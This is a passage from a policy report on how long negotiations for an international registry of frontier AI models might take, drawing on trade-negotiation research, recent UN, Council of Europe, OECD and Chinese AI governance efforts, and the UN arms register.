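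The members also need a way to change the rules. Compute thresholds go out of date, and McKernon and colleagues suggest reviewing standards every year or two. If every member had to ratify every change, the registry would soon list the wrong models. A technical committee that could change the threshold by majority vote would be much faster, but it would let other countries help decide what a leading AI state's companies must file. Developers would want warning of any change, and probably a delay before it applied to them.

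An expiry date can make the first agreement easier to reach. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) compared a random sample of international agreements on different subjects. Agreements with no fixed end took twice as long to negotiate as those that were due to expire or were short-term for other reasons. The longer the terms will last, the more a government gains by holding out for better ones. A registry with a five-year trial period might open sooner for the same reason, though its members would have to negotiate again before the trial ended.

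### A draft entry for one model

To illustrate these disagreements, suppose a fictional American company, Northlake, fills in a draft form with six fields for its new frontier model. The objections in the table are inferences, although McKernon and colleagues discuss several of the underlying risks, including theft, sabotage and leaks to competitors.

| Field and draft entry | Developer | Leading AI state | State without laboratories | Civil-society group |
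|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: Northlake Inc., Delaware | Will give its name but not its owners or customers | Does not want defence customers listed | Wants a contact who must answer in an emergency | Wants the companies that build on the model named too |
| Training compute: 3 × 10^26 operations | An exact figure helps competitors estimate its costs and efficiency | Rivals could work out how much its chips can do | Has nobody who can interpret the figure | A low figure may make a dangerous model look safe |
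| Location of training: one site in Texas, one in Abu Dhabi | Thieves and saboteurs would know where to go | Data centres are strategic assets | Wants to know if its citizens' data went there | Wants exact sites, to check power and water use |
| Evaluation results: low biological risk; can carry out some cyberattacks unaided | Companies that test more have more bad news to report | Details could help attackers | Wants tests in its own languages | The developer chose and ran the tests itself |
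| Security measures: encrypted model files, access for 40 staff | A full description is a guide for burglars | Foreign intelligence services would read it | Wants a warning if someone steals the model | Nobody independent has checked the claim |
| Release date: 1 March 2028 | Early filing reveals its launch plans | Opposes any waiting period before release | Wants the date for its own market, with notice | Wants the date when internal use began |

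Some of these objections are easy to meet. Northlake could report its compute in a band, such as 10^26 to 10^27 operations, which would still show that the model qualified. It could file the release date a week ahead under seal. The developer's name is already widely known, so the argument about identity would be over owners and customers.

The location field is harder to agree on because Northlake and the US government both want to hide the sites. Letting only governments see the field would satisfy Northlake, which is worried about burglars, but not the US government, which is worried about other governments. The Abu Dhabi site adds another difficulty, because the United Arab Emirates might argue that a model trained partly on its territory belongs partly on its list.

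Evaluation results would probably cause the longest argument. The state without laboratories and the civil-society group both want more testing than Northlake did, and they want different tests. The US government wants less detail written down. A one-line summary from an independent evaluator might satisfy all four, but they would then have to agree on who counts as independent and who pays the evaluator. Many of the compromises settle a dispute about one field by creating a new rule that the parties must also negotiate.

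### The arithmetic of consensus

The simplest reason more parties slow a negotiation is that any two of them may have their own dispute, as the United States and China would over chips. N parties form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so 9 parties form 36 pairs and the UN's 193 members form 18,528. The negotiation takes less work than these numbers suggest, because a chair can circulate one draft and collect 193 sets of comments instead of having every pair meet separately.

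A second calculation concerns consensus, which means adopting a text when no party formally objects. Suppose each party independently has a 0.99 probability of accepting a given text. The probability that all N accept is then 0.99^N, which is about 0.91 for 9 parties and 0.14 for 193. For 193 parties to have the same chance of agreeing as 9, each could reject only about one text in 2,000. If negotiators proposed a new text after each failure, with the same odds each time, 9 parties would need 1.1 attempts on average and 193 would need about seven.

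Governments do not decide independently. Small states often wait to see what a powerful ally does, and a serious AI accident could make nearly every government more willing to sign at the same time. When decisions move together, unanimous agreement is more likely than the formula implies. If all 193 states followed a single leader, the probability would again be 0.99. Negotiators also revise a text after each refusal to win over whoever refused, so later attempts should have better odds than the first. But 0.99 is a generous estimate for a text that the United States or China dislikes, and a firm refusal from either would prevent consensus whatever the other 192 states decided.

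Blocs reduce the number of separate decisions. If the EU's 27 members took one position, there would be 167 parties instead of 193, and the chance of consensus would rise from 0.14 to 0.19. If ten blocs covered the whole world, the chance would be 0.90. The real gain is smaller, because each bloc must first agree among its own members, and a common position that took months to reach is hard to change later.

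If negotiators put eight decisions to the parties one at a time, with the same odds for each, even 9 parties would agree on all eight slightly less than half the time. A package deal bundles the decisions, so a party can accept a loss on one in return for a gain on another. A state without laboratories might accept confidential entries if the agreement also paid for training its officials or gave it access to computing power. A package can also give different duties to different states. Gilligan (2004) argues in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that a wider membership need not make such an agreement shallower. But one unresolved item in a package can hold up all the others.

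Majority voting changes the result most. Under the same assumptions, allowing one refusal among 193 parties would raise the chance of agreement from 0.14 to 0.42, and allowing three would raise it to 0.87. A two-thirds majority, or 129 states, would be practically certain, even if each state's probability of accepting fell to 0.8 and consensus became practically impossible.

The voting rule also affects how hard parties bargain. In *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2024) model a negotiation in which at least three players divide a fixed sum. Before each round, every player can announce the smallest share it will accept. The announcement binds with some probability. Otherwise, the player finds an excuse to drop it, as a government might when new scientific evidence undermines its public position. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division, and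 the others vote. If the proposal fails, they start again, and everyone loses something from the delay.

When every player must agree, the model always has an equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player gains by abandoning alone) in which all players make extreme demands, each gambling that the others will have to back down. This delays agreement, and the delay grows with the number of players. When a proposal needs the consent of all but one player, there is no delay, because the proposer can leave out the greediest player and the players therefore compete to ask for less. Miettinen and Vanberg also mention that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) missed a December 2002 deadline for a deal on patent rules because a single member prevented consensus.

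This result applies only partly to an AI registry. The members would be pooling information more than dividing a fixed prize. More importantly, leaving out the most demanding party works only if the others can do without it, and a registry of frontier models needs the United States. A majority in the UN General Assembly couldn't oblige it to submit entries either. Majority voting would be much more useful after states had joined, for decisions such as moving a threshold or adding a field.

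### How long negotiations take in practice

Most of the direct evidence on how the number of parties affects delay comes from trade negotiations. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news reports for the days when governments announced each negotiation and reached a deal. The average gap was 28 months.

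They then used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates the rate at which ongoing talks conclude and how that rate varies with features of the talks. The coefficient on the natural logarithm of the number of partners was −0.642, so doubling the number of partners multiplies the rate by 2^−0.642, or about 0.64. At any given moment, talks among four countries are therefore about 36% less likely to conclude than otherwise similar talks between two. Having partners in more than one region cuts the rate by about half. Richer countries and those more open to trade finish sooner.

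The finding holds in most of the extra tests, but the coefficient falls to −0.504 and is no longer statistically significant in one that controls for the participation of the United States, the EU and other trade blocs together. Many of the largest agreements involve a bloc, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the number of parties from the effect of bloc participation. The sample also includes only agreements that governments signed, leaving out negotiations that collapsed or never ended. If large groups fail more often, the real effect is bigger than the estimate.

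Moser and Rose also list the worldwide trade rounds under the WTO and its predecessor. The first, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months. The Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months, and the Doha Round, with 153, had gone 123 months without a result when they wrote. They conclude that duration has grown consistently with the number of participants, but their figures are less regular than that. The round of 1950 and 1951 had 38 participants and took seven months, while the next two had only 26 each and took 16 and 22 months. The later rounds also dealt with much more than tariffs, so it is impossible to tell from nine cases how much of the delay was due to the number of participants.

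*Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016), a larger study covering 198 trade negotiations after 1990, found a similar effect from the number of parties and looked more closely at the content of agreements. India and Sri Lanka signed after 26 days, while Australia and South Korea needed nearly 14 years. Allowing for other differences, each additional member made negotiations about 2% longer, so ten more made them about a quarter longer.

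Both studies find that more parties slow negotiations, but neither can predict how long the 193 UN members would take to agree on an AI registry. Moser and Rose's estimate implies that going from 9 parties to 193 would cut the rate at which talks conclude to about a seventh. Lechner and Wüthrich's formula, taken literally, would make the talks more than fifty times longer, which is absurd. The largest negotiation in their data had 91 members, and the average had fewer than seven.

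Several of Lechner and Wüthrich's other findings bear on the design of a registry:

- Clauses that let a country suspend its duties in hard times shortened negotiations, and strict conditions on using those clauses lengthened them.
- Negotiations lasted about 64% longer when at least one country was signing its first trade agreement. Almost every government would be new to an international AI registry.
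- Democracies usually finished faster than autocracies, but their advantage disappeared once a new agreement required them to go beyond their earlier ones on about 19% of the provisions that the researchers tracked.
- Countries whose earlier agreements resembled each other were more likely to start negotiating. Once they had started, the resemblance made no clear difference to how long they took.

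The last of these may matter most for AI. If AI negotiations resemble trade negotiations, the differences between the tests used in the EU, California and China may do more to keep governments from starting talks than to prolong talks already under way.

Deeper agreements also take longer. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* links provisions that go beyond ordinary trade rules to longer negotiations and slower ratification, and advises governments that want a quick agreement to negotiate with one partner at a time. It also associates domestic political constraints with longer talks, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that democracies negotiate quickly. This suggests that elections can push leaders to finish talks while parliaments make finishing harder.

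EU law-making provides evidence from beyond trade. Hertz and Leuffen (2011, *Too big to run?*) analysed the laws and decisions that the European Commission proposed between 1976 and 2006, and found that a larger membership slowed them down. Earlier studies had not found this. EU law-making also did not stall after ten countries joined at once in 2004, although other reforms in the same period make the effect of the larger membership hard to isolate.

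Researchers agree more about the voting rule. Häge reports in *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union* that existing studies consistently find faster decisions when a qualified majority of member states is enough. They also find that governments take longer to decide when their aims diverge more. Häge's computer simulation, in which negotiators join coalitions to avoid being outvoted, reproduces the effect of the number of parties, but diverging aims make only a marginal difference in it. Studies of real laws contradict the simulation on that point, so it is weak evidence for its other results.

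The length of negotiations can also depend on an agreement's subject and who proposes it. Simonelli (2011) collected data on 168 multilateral agreements for *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*. When an intergovernmental organisation such as the UN made the first proposal, negotiations on security took longer, while those on other subjects were shorter. A UN proposal for a registry might therefore move faster if governments treated it as a technical standard rather than arms control, though the Security Council's interest in AI makes them less likely to do so.

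### What companies and civil society add

Companies, researchers and campaigners already attend most international meetings on AI, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that states still decide what goes on the agenda, what the text says and how to carry it out. When a decision requires consensus, only states therefore have a veto, however many other groups attend. Companies and campaigners affect the result mostly by changing what states will accept.

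They mainly contribute knowledge. Erdélyi and Goldsmith argue that regulators of complex fields generally lack the expertise and resources to manage alone, and that AI makes both problems worse. Few foreign ministries could say how to count the compute in a model that a company has retrained several times, or whether two laboratories' cyberattack tests measure the same thing. According to Xinhua, Sam Altman asked the Security Council for common standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities and risks. Without such standards, nobody could compare the evaluation field in Northlake's entry with anyone else's. Campaigners and academic researchers contribute different knowledge, such as which systems have already hurt people and which facts an outsider would need to show it.

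More parties can also make the rules easier to accept. Developers who have helped to design a form are less likely to call it unworkable, and the public may trust a confidential registry more if independent researchers can inspect it. Erdélyi and Goldsmith expect early involvement to produce rules that better reflect what society as a whole wants. But that depends on who takes part, and a large company can afford far more lobbyists than a patients' group.

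Companies bring interests as well as expertise, and those interests have been changing. Frontier developers used to urge governments to act quickly without slowing AI development, as Stokel-Walker describes. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower development until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the idea but did not help work out the details. Since a registry is mostly details, their support in principle is a poor guide to what they would say about Northlake's form.

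Companies also have different interests. A large laboratory with a legal department may not mind a form that would be a serious burden for a start-up. Developers of open models have a particular reason to worry about a field that records openness. Nobody can withdraw an open model once people have copied it, and McKernon and colleagues expect that such models may face stricter rules in future. Some civil-society groups want everything published, while others fear that detailed test results would help people misuse a model.

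The EU's experience suggests that the effect on speed depends on how much power the extra participants get. The studies that Häge reviews all find that laws take longer where the European Parliament has a stronger role. The Parliament is an elected legislature, so the comparison with companies is loose. Even so, a negotiation that gave companies or campaigners a vote would probably slow down more than one that only asked for their advice. States could use that advice on the technical parts of the form, such as how to measure compute, and keep the political choices about access and penalties for themselves. Amodei advised the Security Council to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A registry that began with only a model's name, developer and emergency contact would leave much less to negotiate, though governments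 would learn very little about the model from it.

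## How long have international negotiations on AI taken so far?

In September 2024, the UN's members decided to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual forum on AI governance. They agreed on the rules for both within 11 months, and the forum first met ten months later. The G7's seven member states took about 21 months to produce a voluntary reporting form for AI developers. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, negotiated a binding AI treaty in about two years, but in June 2026, two years after its adoption, the treaty had no date for entering into force. The number of parties alone therefore doesn't explain which negotiations went quickly, and how much the agreements required of governments seems to matter more.

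None of these projects is a registry of AI models, so they are evidence about one only by analogy.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) traces the idea of a UN panel to a 2021 report in which Guterres called for stronger global governance of new technologies. In 2023 Guterres convened an advisory body on AI, which in 2024 recommended a scientific body and a policy dialogue. UN members accepted both recommendations on 22 September 2024 by adopting the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital cooperation. The Compact did not specify who would choose the scientists or what the dialogue could decide.

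Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on those points. They first consulted member states on 17 January 2025, almost four months after the Compact, according to the timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. They heard from companies, researchers and campaigners in February, and published a "zero draft", the first full text, on 19 March. By the end of May, delegates had gone through that draft five times and its first revision three times. Three more revisions followed before the General Assembly adopted a final text in August.

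#### Choosing the scientists

The zero draft proposed two tiers, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, an alliance of civil-society groups that follows digital policy. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run the panel, and the General Assembly would elect a 40-member advisory committee to contribute to their reports. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), signed by several organisations, objected that the draft did not explain how much influence the committee would have, and that the committee might "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings. The letter added that unpaid experts would have little reason to serve on a panel that was not truly independent.

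The first revision, on 15 May, replaced the two tiers with a single panel of 40 scientists, chosen by an independent committee of 20. Governments would elect half the committee through a new body, the Plenary on AI, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) explains that the Plenary would also meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work. This process gave the scientists some protection from governments, but the UN would have had to set up two more bodies before it could appoint any scientists to the panel.

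The second revision, 20 days later, dropped both bodies. The Secretary-General would now invite applications and recommend a closed list of 40 names, and the General Assembly would appoint them. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by Global Partners Digital, a human-rights group that had followed the talks from the start, called this revision "a clear regression" and its appointment process more state-centric. That is only partly fair, because the Secretary-General would draw up the list, and governments could only approve or reject it. But the group had reason to worry about nominations. The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), asked the Secretary-General to consider nominations from member states "and other nominations". The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for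 the establishment and functioning* (2025), kept only those from member states.

Later drafts made the rules on independence stricter. The second revision encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, and the third required them to. The third also barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members of any nationality, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The fourth applied the two-member limit to employers and other affiliations instead of nationality, and the final text applies it to both.

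#### The role of outside groups

Campaigners also wanted a larger part in the Dialogue. Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* complained that the zero draft centred on governments and broke with 20 years of more open UN practice on digital policy. The first revision partly met this demand by providing for "multistakeholder" discussions of particular themes. The second revision applied that word to the plenary meeting instead and called the discussions "thematic". Global Partners Digital interpreted this as limiting outside groups to one part of the meeting. The final resolution kept the second revision's wording, though it also describes the whole Dialogue as involving "all relevant stakeholders".

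In June 2025 the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, declared that it could not support the draft. It asked for governments to have primacy in global AI governance and for more help for developing countries with their own AI policies and laws. The final resolution appears to reflect some of these demands. The second revision had listed "capacity gaps" among the Dialogue's topics without elaborating, but the final text mentions access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries.

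#### The declaration that governments dropped

For a future registry, the most important disagreement was over what the Dialogue could produce. Under the first revision, the Dialogue's co-chairs would have prepared a declaration on AI governance for the General Assembly to adopt. The second revision replaced the declaration with a chapter on AI in the coming review of the Compact. The third proposed a separate resolution on AI governance. The fourth went further, calling for intergovernmental negotiations on a declaration, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

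Negotiators spent three months adding and removing a commitment to negotiate, then settled on a much weaker text that provides only for "consultations to agree on common understandings on priority areas". The text also limits the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. An agreement to register models would need far more precise wording than a declaration of principles.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, five months after the zero draft. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its priorities. The United States could have prevented consensus by demanding a vote, but did not. On the same day it demanded one on a minor matter, cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was the only country to vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes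 Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States may have let the AI resolution pass because it required very little of the country. The panel can only advise, the Dialogue can't bind anyone, and the UN provided no new money from its regular budget for the Dialogue, according to Camelli and de Mooij.

#### The vote of February 2026

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the 40 places. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres announced a list on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly appointed everyone on it eight days later.

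This time the United States asked for a vote. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026)). The other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped to run a state-owned bank. Two of the panel's 40 experts were American nominees.

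A majority vote settled the panel's appointments in one afternoon, despite the American objection. If appointments had required consensus, that objection could have left the panel without members. Outvoting the United States on a list of scientists has few practical consequences, because the panel summarises published research and, unlike a registry of frontier models, can do its work without American help.

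Several governments warned at the time that the panel still had to earn its authority. Britain's representative wanted the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The EU considered the panel's independence essential to its legitimacy.

#### What happened in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten months later than the zero draft had planned. The draft had scheduled it for New York in September 2025, when the UN held a launch meeting instead. According to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (CADE, 2026), more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gives figures of 4,200 people and nearly 170 states. By either count, more than four-fifths of the UN's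 members attended.

The scientific panel presented a preliminary report there, less than five months after its appointment. Guterres announced several initiatives, including a child-safety pledge, a global fund for AI and a scheme for environmental transparency (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*).

The governments did not negotiate a joint text. The two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote an 18-page summary and released it on 8 September. It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

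- AI has great promise for development, as long as governments weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit.
- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

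The points of common ground listed by the co-chairs are very general, and a registry of models isn't among them. Including human rights may overstate the agreement. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement from the Group of 77 and China, and none to human rights in those from Japan or Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly invoked human-rights law. The co-chairs could list human rights as common ground because governments did not have to approve the summary line by line. The summary does acknowledge that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

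The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) concludes from Geneva that having every country present gives the process legitimacy but makes substantive agreement harder, much as McKernon and colleagues assumed in 2024. Oweke's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* (2026) explains why many developing countries accept this difficulty. They have spent years trying to correct tax and debt rules that they had little part in writing, and they would rather help write the AI rules from the beginning.

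The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must try to produce the "common understandings" for the review of the Compact. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) puts that review in September 2027, but Oweke expects it between October 2027 and August 2028. Oweke notes that governments could then let the Dialogue negotiate outcomes, start talks on a legal instrument, or close both bodies.

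On this route, a registry would therefore probably not get a negotiating mandate until at least three years after the Compact. The General Assembly could pass a separate resolution sooner, but the closest existing proposal has made little visible progress. In January 2026, Camelli and de Mooij suggested that the first two Dialogues should produce a roadmap with minimum standards for what developers document and disclose, and templates for countries to recognise each other's rules. Both would be a useful basis for a common filing form. The first Dialogue ended without an agreement to draft the standards or the templates.

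### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe took just under two years to negotiate its treaty on AI. The negotiating committee first met in April 2022 and finished the text in March 2024, and the Council adopted it that May. Work on whether a treaty was feasible had begun in 2019. The committee included the Council's 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states, among them the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico.

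The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* requires states to make sure that AI systems respect those values, including by providing for risk assessments and ways to challenge decisions. The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover the private sector. The EU and campaigners wanted it to, while the United States and several other states wanted it to cover only public bodies.

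Under the compromise, the convention covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state can either apply the convention's duties or deal with the risks by other suitable means. States may also exempt activities that protect national security, and the convention does not apply to national defence. These concessions made it easier for countries outside Europe to sign. But a registry that gave states the same choice about private companies would be of little use, because those companies develop most frontier models and any state could substitute another measure for registration.

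The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and ten parties signed that day, including the United States and the EU. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. When Albania signed on 15 June 2026, there were 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026), so the number took 21 months to double. This count understates the convention's reach, since the EU signed on behalf of its 27 members.

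Ratification has been slower still. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification can count towards the five but not the three. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that the EU ratified on 15 May 2026, but gives no date for the convention's entry into force for the EU.

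The EU was one of the strongest supporters of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and already had stricter rules in its own AI Act. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even so, the EU took 20 months to ratify the convention after signing it. The United States signed under President Biden, but the Trump administration's hostility to global governance makes American ratification unlikely. A treaty-based registry could face the same problem and have many signatories but no legal power to collect entries.

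### Two voluntary frameworks run by the OECD

The G7's reporting framework is the closest of these projects to an AI registry. G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. They then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire with developers in 2024 and opened the final version in February 2025. It published the first answers that April, from 20 organisations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

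The questionnaire asks, among other things, how a company identifies risks, secures its systems, reports on their capabilities and manages its own staff. The answers are public, and all companies use the same form, which makes comparison easier. But each report describes a company's general practices, not a particular model. The reports don't show how many frontier models a developer has or how much compute it used to train them. Filing is voluntary, and nobody independently verifies the answers. Several leading American developers cooperated partly because the framework left them so much control over what they disclosed.

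The OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents is mainly a template. The organisation published a survey of existing definitions in October 2023, agreed on its own definition of an incident in May 2024, and released the template in February 2025. The template has 29 fields, including what happened, when and where, how severe the harm was, and which AI system was involved. Users must fill in only seven of them.

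Governments have no duty to adopt the template, and the OECD did not open an international office to receive reports when it released the template. But countries that set up their own reporting systems could use it to collect compatible information. Many of the speakers at the Security Council in September 2026 asked for shared incident reporting, and the definition and form could save their governments some work. Those governments would still have to negotiate who must report, how quickly, and which other governments may read the reports.

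### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China moved faster than any of these groups. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed an intergovernmental World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China launched it a year later, in July 2026.

China had several advantages. It could write the proposal itself, offer a host city and invite the countries most likely to agree. Governments that disliked the idea could stay out, so they could not delay it the way they could delay a UN text that needed consensus. When China announced the plan, it emphasised cooperation on innovation, help for developing countries, and closer alignment of rules and standards. None of these aims required members to disclose information about their companies' models.

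The organisation could host a registry later, but getting rival governments to use it would be much harder than launching the organisation with willing members. The United States would be very unlikely to send it information on American models, and some other Western governments would probably hesitate too.

### What separated the fast from the slow

The table gives times in months from the start of each project. The start is the Compact for the UN, the first meeting of the negotiating committee for the Council of Europe, and the first published survey for the OECD's incident framework.

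| Project | States involved | Start | Text or form agreed | In operation | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 193 | September 2024 | August 2025 (11 months) | Members appointed February 2026 (17 months) | Advice only |
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 | September 2024 | August 2025 (11 months) | First session July 2026 (21 months) | None |
| Council of Europe convention | 57, plus the EU | April 2022 | May 2024 (25 months) | No date set by June 2026 (50 months) | Binding once in force, for states that ratify |
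| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | 7, plus the EU | May 2023 | February 2025 (21 months) | First reports April 2025 (23 months) | Voluntary |
| OECD incident framework | 38 | October 2023 | February 2025 (16 months) | Template only, with no shared filing office at launch | Voluntary |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and the states that joined | July 2025 | By July 2026 | July 2026 (12 months) | Intergovernmental organisation |

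The UN had by far the most parties but agreed on a text sooner than the G7. The UN only had to arrange a panel and a meeting, while the G7 had to design a form for companies to fill in. This is consistent with the finding from trade talks that more parties slow negotiations, because that finding compares talks that are otherwise similar. In July 2026 Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The Assembly had reached agreement a year earlier, on a text that required almost nothing of its members.

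The comparison also depends on the starting date. The UN's first Dialogue would have taken nearly five years if counted from the Secretary-General's 2021 report, and the G7's form would have taken 15 months instead of 21 if counted from its code of conduct. The UN looks fast partly because governments had already accepted the basic idea in the Compact before the detailed talks began, and a registry has no such mandate yet.

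Timing varies more clearly with legal force. The convention took longest to negotiate, and it is the only project that needed national ratifications before it could take effect. The UN resolution took effect at once, and companies could answer the G7 questionnaire as soon as it opened. The EU database, which combines binding law with detailed filing requirements, is on course to take more than six years. By contrast, 32 states joined the 2026 Call for Control within two months because they only had to sign it.

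Drafting probably mattered too, though its effect is harder to isolate. A small group controlled the text in each of the quicker projects: Costa Rica and Spain at the UN, the OECD's staff, or the Chinese government. Good drafting can spare delegates from writing a document together, sentence by sentence, but it evidently can't make up for a difficult subject, since the Council of Europe also had professional staff and a single committee and still took longer.

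The extra parties at the UN seem to have affected the content more than the timetable. Negotiators met their goal of a resolution before the next session of the General Assembly, but they dropped the independent appointment committee and the declaration. The Council of Europe similarly finished its treaty by giving states a choice over how to treat private companies. Both texts also leave out military AI. The length of the negotiations therefore understates the effect of a wide membership. Negotiators working on a registry could keep to a two-year timetable by similarly making filing optional for companies or exempting any model that an army uses, but the registry would then omit many of the models that governments most want to know about.

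Six projects are too few to estimate the separate effects of membership, legal force and ambition, especially since the two UN bodies came from one negotiation. The table also includes only projects that produced something. Stokel-Walker reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, told an audience in Geneva that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. If he is right, the slowest negotiations are missing because governments have not begun them.

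## How did earlier international registers come about?

Some international registers have started much faster than others. Medical journals took less than a year to make researchers register clinical trials, while governments took about 18 years to open a register of financial claims on aircraft. The UN also opened its register of arms sales quickly, 16 months after the General Assembly voted for it, but only 52 of the 193 members reported in 2012. Registers have filled up where an entry gave the registrant a legal right or where someone with power refused to deal with anyone who had not registered, and they have done worst where filing depended on goodwill.

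### The UN arms register

The UN Register of Conventional Arms gained support after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 with weapons it had bought from many countries. Japan and members of the European Community wanted a public record of arms sales so that other governments could notice a dangerous build-up sooner. The General Assembly created the register by resolution in December 1991. A panel of government experts worked out the details in 1992, and the first reports were due in 1993.

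Each year the UN asks its members how many heavy weapons they exported and imported, in seven categories such as tanks, warships and missiles. It also asks about small arms, and states may add the weapons they hold or buy from their own factories. Reporting is voluntary, and states get little in return beyond some credit for openness. The *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), asks governments with no transfers to file a "nil" report, because otherwise nobody can tell whether they had no transfers or just didn't report.

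According to a review by government experts for the United Nations (2016), no member had ever voted against a resolution on the register. But of the 163 states that voted for such a resolution in 2011 or 2013, 69 filed nothing from 2011 to 2015. Even among the 96 states that co-sponsored the 2011 resolution, a quarter filed nothing in those years. Signatures on a declaration about AI may be an equally poor guide to which governments would submit entries to an AI registry.

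More than 120 states reported in the early 2000s, 113 in 2007 and 52 in 2012. Nil (empty) reports account for roughly 47 of the 61 lost between 2007 and 2012, having fallen from about 60 (53% of the total) to about 13 (25%). The number of states reporting exports held fairly steady at about 31 a year, while the number reporting imports fell from an average of 42 in 2008–2011 to 27 in 2012–2015.

The experts considered several reasons for the decline. A country that buys its weapons abroad has to reveal more than one that makes its own. Some governments lack the records or staff to report, and no African state reported in 2015. Small arms were also not a main category, although they worried many governments more than tanks did. An AI registry limited to frontier models could seem just as remote to a government that worries mainly about hiring software or welfare algorithms.

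In September 2022, UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* warned that the register might be dying. Only 40 states had reported on their 2021 transfers by the end of August. But many governments file late, and by August 2026 the total for 2021 had risen to 65, according to Nijs's *Status of Reporting* (2026). It is therefore fairest to compare counts from the same point in the reporting year. By 23 August 2026, 72 states had reported on 2025, 32 more than UNIDIR counted four years earlier.

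Much of this improvement probably comes from a tick-box that, since 2022, has let members of the Arms Trade Treaty allow the UN to reuse their treaty reports for the voluntary register. The treaty reports are similar to the register's and are required by law. Members gave this permission for 41 of the 70 treaty reports filed for 2025. The UN had not yet processed the first 18 such permissions when UNIDIR counted 40 reports, so the real gain is smaller than 32 reports. European states have had a similar reason to file for much longer, because they have committed politically to exchanging the same reports through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

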